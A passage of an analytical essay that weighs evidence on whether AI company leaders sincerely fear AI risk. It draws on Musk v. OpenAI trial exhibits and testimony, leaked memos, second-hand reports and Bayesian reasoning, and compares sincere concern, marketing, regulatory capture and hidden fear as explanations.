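| Openness | Sutskever to Musk and others, January 2016: OpenAI can stop sharing its science later | Launch announcement, December 2015: OpenAI will encourage researchers to publish and share any patents | They partly conflict |
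| Money | Zilis to Musk, March 2018: Altman is considering an investment with returns capped at 50 times | OpenAI Charter, April 2018: OpenAI's main duty is to humanity, and it will need substantial resources | They address different questions |

The agreement on racing between Brockman's email and the Charter is weaker evidence than it looks, because both were meant to win people over. In the same email, Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool", and he sent it on the day Musk threatened to reduce his involvement to almost nothing. Still, if OpenAI's leaders had privately meant to race whatever the danger, an email to Musk, who was obsessed with beating Google, would have been a natural place to say so.

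Sutskever discussed openness in response to a critic's argument about a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves very quickly from roughly human level to far beyond it. He wrote that if this happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open research would help "someone unscrupulous" with enough hardware. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". In March 2016, Brockman drafted an answer for WIRED's fact-checker saying that OpenAI might later hold back dangerous technology. So within three months of the exchange, the founders were prepared to make the limit on openness public, though the draft did not include the recruitment motive.

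The Charter did not disclose that OpenAI was about to offer investors a return, but it did not promise that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit either. OpenAI's account a year later is harder to defend. In a draft post from March 2019 announcing the new company, OpenAI said that it had considered becoming a for-profit but feared "that doing so would mean giving up our mission". In 2017 the founders had negotiated for weeks over shares in a for-profit company, and the talks collapsed over Musk's demand for control, a dispute driven only partly by fear for the mission.

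### Brockman's journal

Of the exhibits, Brockman's private notes most strongly suggested deceit. In January 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the case before trial and wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive" Musk about keeping the nonprofit (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026, a blog on AI litigation). She was explaining why the case should go to trial, not finding that Brockman had lied. At that stage, a judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could side with the plaintiff, and reads ambiguous evidence in the plaintiff's favour.

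In the entry, dated 6 November 2017, Brockman wrote that the founders could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He appears to have been trying to avoid a false promise. According to OpenAI, Musk had asked for such a commitment as a condition of staying involved, and Brockman and Sutskever never gave it.

Further down, Brockman imagined a fight over converting OpenAI and predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". "Correctly" is the most damaging word in the notes, because Brockman had no reason to flatter Musk in private. But he was describing what might happen if they went ahead with the conversion. In September, the founders had told Musk through Zilis that they would like to continue as a nonprofit, but the November notes include the conclusion that "we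 truly want the b-corp". They may have misled him in September, changed their minds in between, or wanted different things on different days.

Musk's lawyers also quoted Brockman's remark that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him". Brockman was giving a reason not to do it, though "steal the non-profit" sounds like a confession when quoted alone. According to a TechCrunch report reposted by AIChief, he testified that the question at the time was whether to force Musk off the board, which did not happen.

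The published excerpts contain little about the danger of AI, but in one passage Brockman applies something like the test of costly signals to Musk. After talking to Zilis about where billions of dollars might come from, he noted that Musk wouldn't risk his personal money or give up on Mars. If Musk really thought AGI would come first, Brockman wrote, "and change everything, then why not?" The question is fair, but Brockman was annoyed with Musk at the time. Musk could have feared AI and still kept his money because he thought OpenAI was going to fail, which is what he told its founders a few months later.

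### Testimony under oath

Lying about facts under oath is risky because opposing lawyers may have a document that proves the lie. An oath does much less to deter people from misstating their feelings. Musk testified that he had long had "extreme concerns" about AI, and nobody could prosecute him for exaggerating them. He also had a reason to stress them, since he was presenting himself in the case as the defender of OpenAI's original mission. With the jury out of the room, the judge remarked that "despite these risks" Musk was building a company in the same field.

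Musk's emails are a better check on his factual claims. He told jurors that he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit company and "deliberately chose" not to, for the public good. But in November 2015 he had written to Altman that "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better. He then accepted and funded a nonprofit, so his testimony was accurate about the outcome, but it made the choice sound more principled than it was.

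Altman testified that the founders didn't think any one person should control AGI. The emails partly support him, since in June 2015 he proposed a five-person board to decide how OpenAI would use its technology. He also described a "hair-raising" moment in 2017 when Musk, asked what would happen to his control if he died, said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). OpenAI had published a version of that story in January, but the notes published with it do not include the remark, so the story depends on the memories of people who were defending themselves against Musk.

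Questioning in court can also clarify an old statement. In his 2022 text to Musk, Altman wrote, "I personally have no equity and never have". On the stand, he confirmed that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. If he already had that interest in 2022, the text was true only of shares he held directly.

The strongest evidence against Altman came from people who had worked with him. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year collecting proof for the board that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Click2Houston (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former director, said the board removed Altman over a pattern of behaviour involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight".

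Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the example closest to AI safety. She said in a recorded deposition that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model didn't need to go through the company's deployment safety board, which reviews models before release. She checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and found that what he and Altman were saying was "not the same thing". Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) says Altman "lied to her", while Futurism's *Under Oath* says he told her this "incorrectly". The quoted testimony supports Futurism's wording, because it shows that the two accounts differed but not what Altman knew. Messages between Altman and Kwon from that week would help settle that question.

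Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described another lapse, in which Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she said the model posed no huge risk but that the company needed to set strong precedents. OpenAI's lawyers then got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

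These witnesses had interests of their own. Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*, so he stood to lose money by harming the company's reputation. But he also had his own reputation to repair, because he had led the attempt to remove Altman and then publicly regretted it. Murati now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab. Brockman, a defendant, testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyers paid Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who testified about the dangers of AI, $5,000 an hour.

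Their accounts also partly depend on one another. In an earlier deposition, in October 2025, Sutskever said that the screenshots in his memo about Altman had come from Murati. The board then relied partly on that memo. Three people who each saw Altman lie would be much stronger evidence than one person who saw it and told the others. The evidence here falls between those two cases, because Toner and Murati also described their own dealings with him.

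### Dishonesty, restructuring and fear of AI

The evidence is quite different for each of three conclusions that commentary on the case often treats as one: that executives misled their colleagues, that OpenAI abandoned its original structure, and that its leaders never really feared AI.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI changed its structure. It created a company with capped returns in 2019, and in October 2025 it completed a conversion that left a nonprofit in control of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Whether this broke a binding promise remains an open question, which the jury never reached. The change is also poor evidence of whether the founders were afraid, because they would have made it either if they feared Google winning and needed billions to compete or if they wanted to get rich.

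The testimony supports the claim that Altman misled colleagues, at least on some occasions. Several people who worked closely with him said so under oath. But no court has ruled on it, and Altman testified that he believes he is honest and trustworthy. The case against Brockman is weaker because it depends on notes that have an innocent reading.

None of the evidence described here shows that the founders' fear of AI was feigned, and some of it suggests the fear was sincere. On the September 2017 call, Sutskever proposed that the company's mission should be to "minimize ex risk [existential risk] by building friendly AGI". He and Brockman were speaking only to Musk. Musk's lawyers had access to OpenAI's files and would have wanted to use any message in which Altman mocked the idea of dangerous AI, but no such message appears among the well-known exhibits. Its absence is only weak evidence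 of sincerity, because the judge had restricted the subject and the lawyers were looking mainly for evidence about money and promises. Most of the emails also date from 2015 to 2018, so they can't show what anyone believes now.

Evidence of dishonesty makes an executive's warnings less informative. In the earlier example, where believers warned with probability 0.8 and non-believers with probability 0.4, a warning raised a reader's confidence that the executive was sincere from 50% to 67%. Suppose the reader learns that this executive readily tells people what suits him, and raises the probability for non-believers to 0.7. The ratio of the two probabilities falls from 2 to about 1.14, and the same warning now raises confidence only to 53%. The warning has become weak evidence of sincerity, but it still doesn't suggest that he is insincere, because someone who lies to colleagues about a safety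 review can still be afraid of AI.

### Leaked memos

A leaked memo is similar to a court exhibit, but no judge ordered its release, no opposing lawyer can demand the rest of the file, and the author never has to answer questions about it.

In July 2025 WIRED published parts of a message in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't thrilled about it. But he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without Gulf money.

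The memo passes the most important check, authenticity, because Anthropic responded to WIRED's questions about the plan without disputing that the message was real. Anthropic also soon acted in line with the memo when, in September 2025, it named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund among the investors in a $13 billion funding round.

The full text matters for leaked memos as much as for court records. A reader who saw only the line about bad people would think Amodei had stopped caring who benefits from AI. Elsewhere in the memo, he distinguished between taking money from Gulf states and letting them host large data centres, which he still opposed because it would give authoritarian governments power over the technology. Amodei had argued publicly that democracies must keep the lead in AI. The memo doesn't contradict that argument, but it shows he was willing to take Gulf money to stay at the frontier.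 That decision is consistent with believing that a careful company has to be among the leaders, and also with just wanting to win.

The leaker's motive is unknown. An employee who objected to the plan would have had reason to leak its least flattering lines, and a reporter looking for hypocrisy would have had reason to print them. Such motives don't make the lines false, but they affect which ones reach the public.

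Amodei may also have written with outside readers in mind. He warned staff that the decision would cause a communications problem and that outsiders would accuse the company of hypocrisy. Anthropic already had hundreds of employees, and he had to assume that one of them might share a memo about a controversial decision. Even so, he included admissions that a press officer would have cut, which makes the memo more informative than a public statement would have been.

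An OpenAI memo from March 2024 is much closer to a press release, because everyone at the company knew that reporters were asking for its reaction. Musk had just filed an earlier version of his lawsuit, and OpenAI told employees that it "categorically disagrees" with the suit and suggested that he had regrets (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI ‘categorically disagrees’ with Elon Musk’s lawsuit against it*). The memo is good evidence of the company's position but almost no evidence of what its leaders thought of Musk's claims in private.

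A message written in haste can misrepresent its author's views as much as a cautious one. In March 2026 The Information published a message Amodei wrote during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, accusing OpenAI of "safety theater" over its own military contract. The next day he confirmed that the message was real and apologised for its tone, saying that he had written it within hours of bad news and that it did not reflect his considered views. An executive would offer the same apology whether he had overstated his opinion in anger or had been caught giving his real one. To tell which, a reader would need to know what Amodei was saying about OpenAI to the same colleagues a month earlier, and the leak didn't include that.

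## Second-hand reports of private conversations

A leaked memo preserves its author's words, but most private conversations survive only in the participants' memories, and outsiders hear about them only if a participant talks.

Sometimes a named witness quotes a named executive, as when Elon Musk says that Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, insulted him at a party. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who testified for Musk, has told interviewers what the head of one AI company expects to happen, but won't name the company. Other witnesses are anonymous, like the employee who told Obsolete that the founders' fears were usually genuine. Reporters also condense many private conversations into one sentence about what AI leaders think. These reports are easiest to check when both people are named, because the executive can respond and anyone else who was there can correct the story.

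### Ground rules

Reporters and their sources are supposed to agree before a conversation on how the reporter may use it. Newsrooms define the terms a little differently, but these are the usual meanings.

| Ground rule | What the reporter may publish | What the reader can't see |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | The words and the speaker's name | Whatever the reporter left out |
| On background | The information, and often the words, with an agreed description such as "a senior executive" | The name, and so most of the motive |
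| Deep background | The information, without mentioning a source | How many people supplied it, and who they work for |
| Off the record | Nothing, though some reporters then look for the same facts elsewhere | The whole conversation, and how far it steered the reporting |

The description that a reporter and an anonymous source agree on can hide how the source knows something, as well as who the source is. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the AI race, reports that Dario Amodei and other researchers asked OpenAI's board to push Sam Altman out before they left to found Anthropic. It attributes this to five people "familiar with the matter". A person can be familiar with a meeting without having attended it, and some of the five may have heard about it from the others, so there may be fewer than five independent accounts.

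These rules apply to reporters, while a professor or campaigner who repeats an executive's remark on a podcast is guided only by their own discretion. Many newspapers also require an editor to know who an anonymous source is, but a podcast host may not know which executive a guest is quoting.

### Checking a report

Six questions help with any second-hand report, and they work best in this order:

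1. Was the witness present? If not, the reader needs to find out who was, and how many people passed the story on.
2. Does the witness quote the executive or paraphrase? Quotation marks around words that somebody remembers from years ago don't make them exact.
3. Did anyone make a record at the time? A message written the same night is better than a memory.
4. How many independent chains lead back to the conversation? Two guests who both heard a remark make two chains. Ten articles based on one guest make one.
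5. What does the witness gain by telling the story?
6. Could the executive deny it, and did they? An executive whom nobody has named can't usefully deny anything.

The fourth question has a limit when only two people were talking. Metz and colleagues describe a lunch at SpaceX, around 2012, at which Musk explained his plan to colonise Mars. Demis Hassabis replied that it would work so long as superintelligent machines didn't follow and destroy humanity there too. Every account of that exchange must come originally from Musk or Hassabis. Hassabis was looking for investors at the time, and Musk soon invested in his company, DeepMind, so the remark may have been partly a pitch.

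### Larry Page's insult

According to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, Musk testified under oath that Page predicted an AI utopia in 2015 and called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk contains a similar scene, but Thier (2023) reported that Musk was the source for that too. Isaacson places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. Either the two men argued about this more than once or one of the dates is wrong.

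Metz and colleagues place the conversation in July 2015, beside a fire pit at a Napa Valley resort where more than 30 people had gathered for Musk's 44th birthday. They interviewed two of the guests but don't name them or say which details each supplied.

The most useful witness is Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. He attended the party and described the argument, including the accusation of speciesism, in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal essay, dates the conversation to 2017, apparently a confusion with the book's publication date.

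So at least one account, and perhaps as many as three, didn't originate with Musk. The number is uncertain because Tegmark could be one of the two people the Times interviewed. Tegmark isn't neutral, since Musk had given his institute $10 million earlier in 2015. But he published his account years before Musk sued OpenAI, when Musk had much less to gain from the story. Page, who rarely speaks in public, seems never to have confirmed or denied it.

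The remark is therefore well supported, but writers have added to it. Obsolete cites "multiple independent sources" for the claim that Page thinks AI could kill everyone and doesn't seem to care, and says he dismissed efforts to prevent this as "sentimental nonsense". In his book, Isaacson uses that phrase to describe what Page thought of Musk's defence of human consciousness, but doesn't quote Page as saying it. The accounts of the party have Page describing a utopia in which people merge with machines. He also said that different kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win, which is alarming. But someone can value digital minds as highly as human ones without expecting humans to die out. Page also stopped running Google's parent company in 2019, so the story isn't evidence about anyone who leads an AI company today.

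Musk makes a much bigger claim, that OpenAI exists because Page called him a specieist. Only Musk can say what motivated him, and he made this claim as the plaintiff in a case that depended on his good intentions. Altman had already pitched the project to him in May 2015, two months before the party in Napa. Metz and colleagues add that Musk was angry at losing DeepMind to Google. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk's concern was beating Google, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). The insult may well have helped Musk decide, but it can't be the whole explanation.

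### Mark Zuckerberg's dinner

More people witnessed Zuckerberg's attempt to change Musk's mind. Cade Metz described it in the New York Times in 2018, in an article that Pulse Nigeria reprinted as *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the feud over killer robots*, and again in his book *Genius Makers*. On 19 November 2014, Zuckerberg had Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto, along with two researchers from Facebook's AI laboratory and two other Facebook executives. They failed to convince Musk that he was wrong about the danger. Metz's source for what Musk said was Yann LeCun, who ran the laboratory, so the account doesn't depend on Musk. The article and the book count as one investigation because Metz wrote both.

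The evidence is weaker for the motive Metz gives, which is that Zuckerberg worried about what lawmakers would think. A guest could report what Zuckerberg said, but would know his motive only if Zuckerberg had explained it. Obsolete goes further and says Zuckerberg wants people to stop talking about extinction, but someone who simply thought Musk was mistaken might have hosted the same dinner.

Zuckerberg could have denied the story, and there is no sign that he has. He also said much the same in public. *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’* (Lui, 2017) reports that he criticised Musk's views on the dangers of AI during a live broadcast in July 2017. His public remarks make the private account easier to believe but less informative, since anyone who had watched the broadcast already knew what he thought of such warnings.

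### Stuart Russell and the unnamed chief executive

Others have widely repeated Russell's story, but he has also told it himself on the record at least three times. The earliest dated recording is *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, an episode of the podcast The Diary Of A CEO from 4 December 2025, in which he tells it about five minutes in. In this version, the executive foresaw either a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, which would force governments to regulate AI, or a much worse loss of control.

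The fullest printed version is in Whitworth's (2025) interview with Russell, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. Russell says he talked to the executive himself, and that the executive saw an arms race that no company could leave and only governments could stop. The executive didn't expect governments to act without such a disaster, and thought one was "the best we can hope for". NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that in early 2026 Russell told an audience in New Delhi the executive had called it the "best case".

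The substance of Russell's story is the same each time, which suggests that he isn't embellishing it, but all three accounts come from him. He has mentioned no notes, and most of the wording is his paraphrase. Some of the most frightening details in Whitworth's interview are Russell's own examples of what a Chernobyl-scale disaster might be, rather than the executive's. They include a trading attack that causes a global recession and a small engineered pandemic.

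Russell campaigns for regulation and leads an association for safe AI, so the story helps his cause. But he also has a long-standing academic reputation to lose. Only a handful of people run leading AI companies, and if they all publicly denied the conversation, he would be in an awkward position.

Even a perfect transcript wouldn't show whether the executive was sincere. He was talking to one of the best-known advocates of AI safety, and he had nothing to lose by agreeing that the danger was terrible and that he was powerless to stop. According to Russell, the executive feared that any leader who slowed down would "just get replaced". Altman and Amodei have both since paused some of their companies' training and kept their jobs, though the pauses were short.

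In New Delhi, Russell also made the broader claim that "pretty much all the leading CEOs" have admitted an enormous risk and say privately that they wish they could stop. This is weaker evidence than the Chernobyl story because it merges several conversations without indicating who said what. Russell added that only Amodei had said so publicly. Hassabis had come close at Davos in January, when he conditionally supported a pause.

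### Tristan Harris and the 80/20 gamble

Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, told a more shocking story in The Diary Of CEO's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), published a week before Russell's episode. He said that a co-founder of one of the most powerful AI companies had considered a 20% chance that everyone dies and an 80% chance of utopia. According to Harris, the co-founder said he "would clearly accelerate and go for the utopia".

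The recording establishes what Harris said, but not whether he was present when the co-founder spoke. He introduced this as something he had "heard from" the co-founder, but he had just been talking about people who have had private conversations, and moments later he said it was what he "had heard in this particular situation".

Steven Bartlett, the podcast's host, replied that the story was "almost verbatim" what a successful friend had told him about a conversation with the founder of perhaps the biggest AI company. This may be independent confirmation, or both men may have heard about the same conversation through different people. The near-identical wording makes the second explanation more likely. Bartlett said that such stories usually reach him "one step removed".

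The numbers are also easy to misread. As Harris tells it, somebody else put the 80/20 choice to the co-founder, so his answer is evidence of how much risk he would tolerate, not of how much he thinks there is. Even his tolerance is hard to judge without knowing what he thought would happen otherwise. If he believed that a rival would build the same technology with a 30% chance of killing everyone, a 20% chance would seem safer to him.

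Just before this story, Harris quoted a longer passage about AI leaders, which ends with the claim that they "feel they'll die either way" and so prefer to light the fire and see what happens. The passage is a friend's summary of interviews with several people at the top of AI companies, so it would be inaccurate to quote it as one executive's words.

People who are worried about AI also seek Harris out. In The Great Simplification (2026), he says that people inside AI laboratories phoned him and his co-founder in January 2023 and urged them to wake up Washington and the public. An employee who thought the danger exaggerated would have had no reason to call. Harris now leads a group that campaigns on AI and appears in a documentary on the subject, so he hears more from alarmed people and can make more use of what they tell him.

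### An anonymous employee and a newsroom's summary

Garrison Lovely asked an anonymous employee at an AI company whether the major AI founders took existential risk seriously. The employee replied in writing, so the wording is exact, but the message quotes no founder and describes no particular conversation. The employee wrote that the concern is "usually" genuine among "the people talking about x risk". That group may include many people besides the founders and leave out any founder who doesn't discuss the risk, and "usually" allows for exceptions. Lovely writes that the answer matches his own experience of reporting on the industry. His judgment adds some support, though he may have formed it partly by talking to the same people.

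In July 2026, Axios reported on what AI leaders privately fear most. Its reporters put the same question to "almost every AI architect and leader" they met, and almost all named a pathogen that spreads too quietly and quickly to stop. The reporters heard the answers themselves, so their account is more direct than Harris's or Bartlett's, and asking everyone the same question makes the answers easier to compare. But they don't say how many people they asked, and they quote none of them.

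The answers also don't show how worried the executives are, because someone asked which risk worries them most will name one even if none worries them much. The fear they named is people misusing AI, so the report is poor evidence about loss of control. Axios itself calls the scenario plausible but not likely.

The report also reveals little that was secret, since several of the best-known leaders had signed the letter on AI-derived bioweapons the month before. The fear is also convenient for a company with closed models to express, because it can build in safeguards that anyone could strip out of an open model. The leaders may have been sincere, but their agreement would be more impressive if it had emerged before they signed the same letter.

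### Counting witnesses

A story feels more convincing each time a reader comes across it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader starts with odds of 1:3, or a 25% chance, that an executive privately fears extinction. Each report that he does has a likelihood ratio of 3. Three independent reports give

1:3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 9:1, or 90%

If the three reports all repeat one witness, the ratio counts only once:

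1:3 × 3 = 1:1, or 50%

Readers often can't tell which situation they are in. Suppose a witness would tell the story with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.2 if it weren't. Three independent witnesses would then all tell it with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 if it were true and 0.2³ = 0.008 if it weren't. If there is only one witness and two outlets always repeat what he says, the probabilities of seeing three reports stay at 0.6 and 0.2. A reader who thinks the two situations equally likely should average them:

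(0.216 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.408 if true

(0.008 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.104 if not

The ratio is about 3.9, which raises the reader's confidence to only 57%. Averaging 50% and 90% would have given 70%, which is too high because three matching reports are far more common when outlets copy each other than when three separate people all decide to talk.

A shared mistake is a good sign of copying. After the Times published its account of the Napa party, Business Insider wrote that Musk and Page had "started off the night exchanging jokes". The same phrase appears in IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*. Metz and colleagues describe no such jokes in the Times, only that Musk sometimes joked about sleeping on Page's sofa, which somebody probably misread. Both outlets credit the Times and neither has its own witness, so the three articles amount to one piece of reporting.

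### Employees' public warnings

An employee who describes his own fears is giving a first-hand account. In September 2026, for example, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a plan to make a superintelligent system reliably act as people intend.

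Hubinger was responding to the resignation post of Jacob Coxon, who wrote, according to Axios, that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger called this correct, but his own figure covers about six more years. Samuel Marks, their colleague, wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", which includes outcomes other than everyone dying. All three think the danger is grave, but their forecasts differ.

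All three also spoke for other people. Hubinger wrote that "we" believe AI could kill all humans, and Marks attributed a similar belief to AI developers in general. Their posts are much weaker evidence of other people's beliefs than of their own, partly because companies recruit worried people to work on safety, and those people mostly talk to each other. To illustrate with invented numbers, if such posts had a 30% chance of appearing when a company's executives shared the fear and a 20% chance when they didn't, a reader who began 25% confident that the executives shared it would end at 33%.

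Marks's claim that more senior employees are generally more concerned is the most relevant to executives and the easiest to test. An anonymous staff survey that recorded rank would show whether he was right, provided enough senior people answered that none could be identified.

Coxon says he heard executives express fear in private, but for readers this is a second-hand report, and he gives no names, dates or quotations. Hubinger's "correct" may have referred to this claim or only to the one about what people believe. The Axios reporters say that dozens of people inside the companies have sounded "increasingly spooked" to them over several months. This somewhat supports Coxon's claim, but those people may not be executives, and they may include his former colleagues.

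A columnist for Fortune (2026) objected that Coxon offered no proof and named no project that anyone could shut down. The complaint about proof is fair where he describes other people's private fears, since a name and date for even one conversation would have given an executive something to confirm or deny. His failure to name a project matters to a regulator but has little bearing on whether he was telling the truth about what people believe.

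His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios, but its reach doesn't corroborate his account. Four days after the employee resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* under his own name. The essay is better evidence of how worried Amodei was that week than the employee's remark about executives in general.

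## Concern, marketing or regulatory capture

Jacob Coxon wrote in his resignation post that AI developers' fear of their own technology "is not a marketing stunt". Critics have accused AI executives of such a stunt since at least 2023. Others accuse them of seeking rules that would hurt their competitors, or of hiding how frightened they are.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that the executives mean what they say. Garrison Lovely takes this view of the founders of the leading companies. He writes in Obsolete that they have "long histories of caring a lot about the technology" and expected it to have "nearly boundless upside and downside".

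The marketing explanation is that warnings about AI advertise it. Griffin (2023), in *The real reason companies are warning*, compared the 2023 statement on extinction risk to "a reverse marketing campaign", because a product that could end the world must be powerful. Serazio, a professor of communication, argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, or investors would wonder what they were paying for. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), adds that insiders who talk of extinction are claiming that their own work deserves unprecedented investment. Griffin and Serazio both accept that the danger may be real, and Serazio thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

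The third explanation is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself or its largest firms. Obsolete calls Yann LeCun one of the loudest promoters of this charge. In October 2023, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were lobbying heavily and trying to capture the regulators. He feared that their warnings would lead governments to restrict open models, which anyone can download and modify, and leave a few companies in control of AI.

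Arthur Mensch's company, Mistral, also releases open models. During the 2023 negotiations over the EU's AI Act, he argued that lawmakers should regulate products that use AI rather than the underlying models. He accused rivals of "distraction tactics", a charge that overlaps with LeCun's but differs from accusing them of wanting a particular law. Restrictions on open models would also have hurt Meta and Mistral, so self-interest could explain the accusations as well as it explains the warnings.

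Jensen Huang of Nvidia made a different version of the charge in September 2026. "They're actually not asking for more laws," he said. "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have" (full remarks in Hong (2026), *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’* takes him to mean that companies want protection from lawsuits over harm their products cause. Huang cited no bill or clause. The federal law outlined in OpenAI's June blueprint includes no blanket exemption from liability but would eventually override some state laws, so his charge is at most partly right about OpenAI.

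The last explanation, unlike the others, is that leaders are more afraid than they admit. Coxon, Stuart Russell and the blogger thezvi have all made some version of this charge. People who believe it could point to Amodei's September interview with CNN. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Can’t be controlled by a handful’*, he said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but that the chance of something going wrong was very low if people took the right path. The second part sounds like reassurance for a nervous audience, but it is also consistent with his estimate of about 25%, which may include the chance that people take the wrong path.

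More than one of these explanations can be true. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers had both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists from conviction and the bootleggers because the bans closed their competitors. An AI company can employ both kinds of people, and one executive can have both motives. All four explanations would be partly true of a chief executive who is frightened, notices that his warnings impress investors, prefers a law that his own company can easily obey, and leaves his worst fears out of interviews.

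### What each explanation predicts

For each explanation, the table shows what we would expect from an executive if that explanation alone accounted for their statements. An asterisk marks a prediction that also follows from another explanation, so confirming it doesn't help us distinguish between the two.

| | Sincere concern | Marketing | Regulatory capture | Hidden fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
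| Timing | Whenever the danger seems to grow, even with nothing to sell | Around launches and share sales | When lawmakers are writing rules | Quieter as commercial pressure grows |
| Audience | Lawmakers* and the public | Investors, customers and recruits | Lawmakers* | Trusted colleagues |
| Cost | Sometimes accepts a loss | Avoids losses* | Accepts a cost if rivals pay more | Avoids losses* |
| Private remarks | As worried as in public | Less worried* | Less worried* | More worried |
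| Preferred laws | Binding rules on powerful models* | Few, or far in the future | Binding rules on powerful models* | Stricter than the company requests |

Requests for binding rules are the hardest statements to interpret, because either concern or regulatory capture could lead an executive to make them. Critics often cite such requests as proof of capture, and admirers cite them as proof of concern. The details of the rule can help distinguish the two. Suppose an outside audit costs every developer $5 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01% of it on the audit, while a company with revenue of $50 million would spend 10%. An executive who wanted to burden small rivals would therefore want the law to cover them, but one who feared only the most powerful models could accept an exemption for them. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before the vote. The law's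 main duties apply to the largest developers, which counts against the simplest version of the capture charge, that the company wanted to burden smaller rivals.

LeCun's charge is harder to test for rules that affect open models. A company can withdraw a dangerous model that runs only on its own servers, but not one that the public has already downloaded. A duty to withdraw dangerous models would therefore burden Meta and Mistral far more than OpenAI or Anthropic. But a worried executive would also want that duty, because he fears a dangerous model that nobody can withdraw. Readers would need evidence from his private remarks, or from losses he accepts, to judge his motive.

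### The technology leaders who play the risk down

Lovely's 2024 survey of technology leaders tests both the marketing and regulatory capture explanations. He argues that if talk of extinction served large technology firms, their executives should be "some of its biggest proselytizers", yet Nadella, Zuckerberg, Huang and Bezos all played down the danger. Zuckerberg said in April 2024 that nothing he or others would be working on in the next year was close to posing an existential risk. Huang compared AI to a microwave oven and said, "I know how it works, so there's nothing there." Bezos thought AI was more likely to save people than destroy them.

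This is a good argument against a Big Tech conspiracy, which was Lovely's target, but a weaker one against the charge that OpenAI and Anthropic in particular gain from frightening people. A reader of Obsolete replied that companies with different market strategies need different messages, and gave an example from a paper on the politics of open AI. In that example, Microsoft could gain from both sides of the debate over open models. Its software platform GitHub, which depends on open-source code, lobbied to keep open models free of regulation, while OpenAI, which Microsoft had funded, argued that models above a certain threshold should not be open.

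The reply fits the four leaders quite well. Nvidia sells chips to almost every developer, so a slowdown could hurt its sales. Meta has given many of its models away, and Microsoft and Amazon sell computing services to businesses that want to feel safe.

But large technology companies also own parts of the AI laboratories. Amazon announced an investment in Anthropic in September 2023, and three months later Bezos repeated in an interview that the danger was small. If talk of extinction made Anthropic more valuable, he would have gained too, so he had a reason at least to leave such talk unchallenged. The same is true of Nadella and OpenAI. Even if neither man thought about it this way, their remarks fit somewhat poorly with the theory that fear raises the laboratories' value.

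Most of the pattern Lovely found persisted into 2026, and Huang became more emphatic. He told CBS in September that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and that people saying otherwise must have "ulterior reasons", though he admitted he didn't know their motives. When the interviewer asked why Americans should trust him, given Nvidia's incentives, he answered that the company's success depended on the safe use of AI (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*). Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, reports that Huang has also suggested some of the talk is meant to bring business to the cybersecurity industry.

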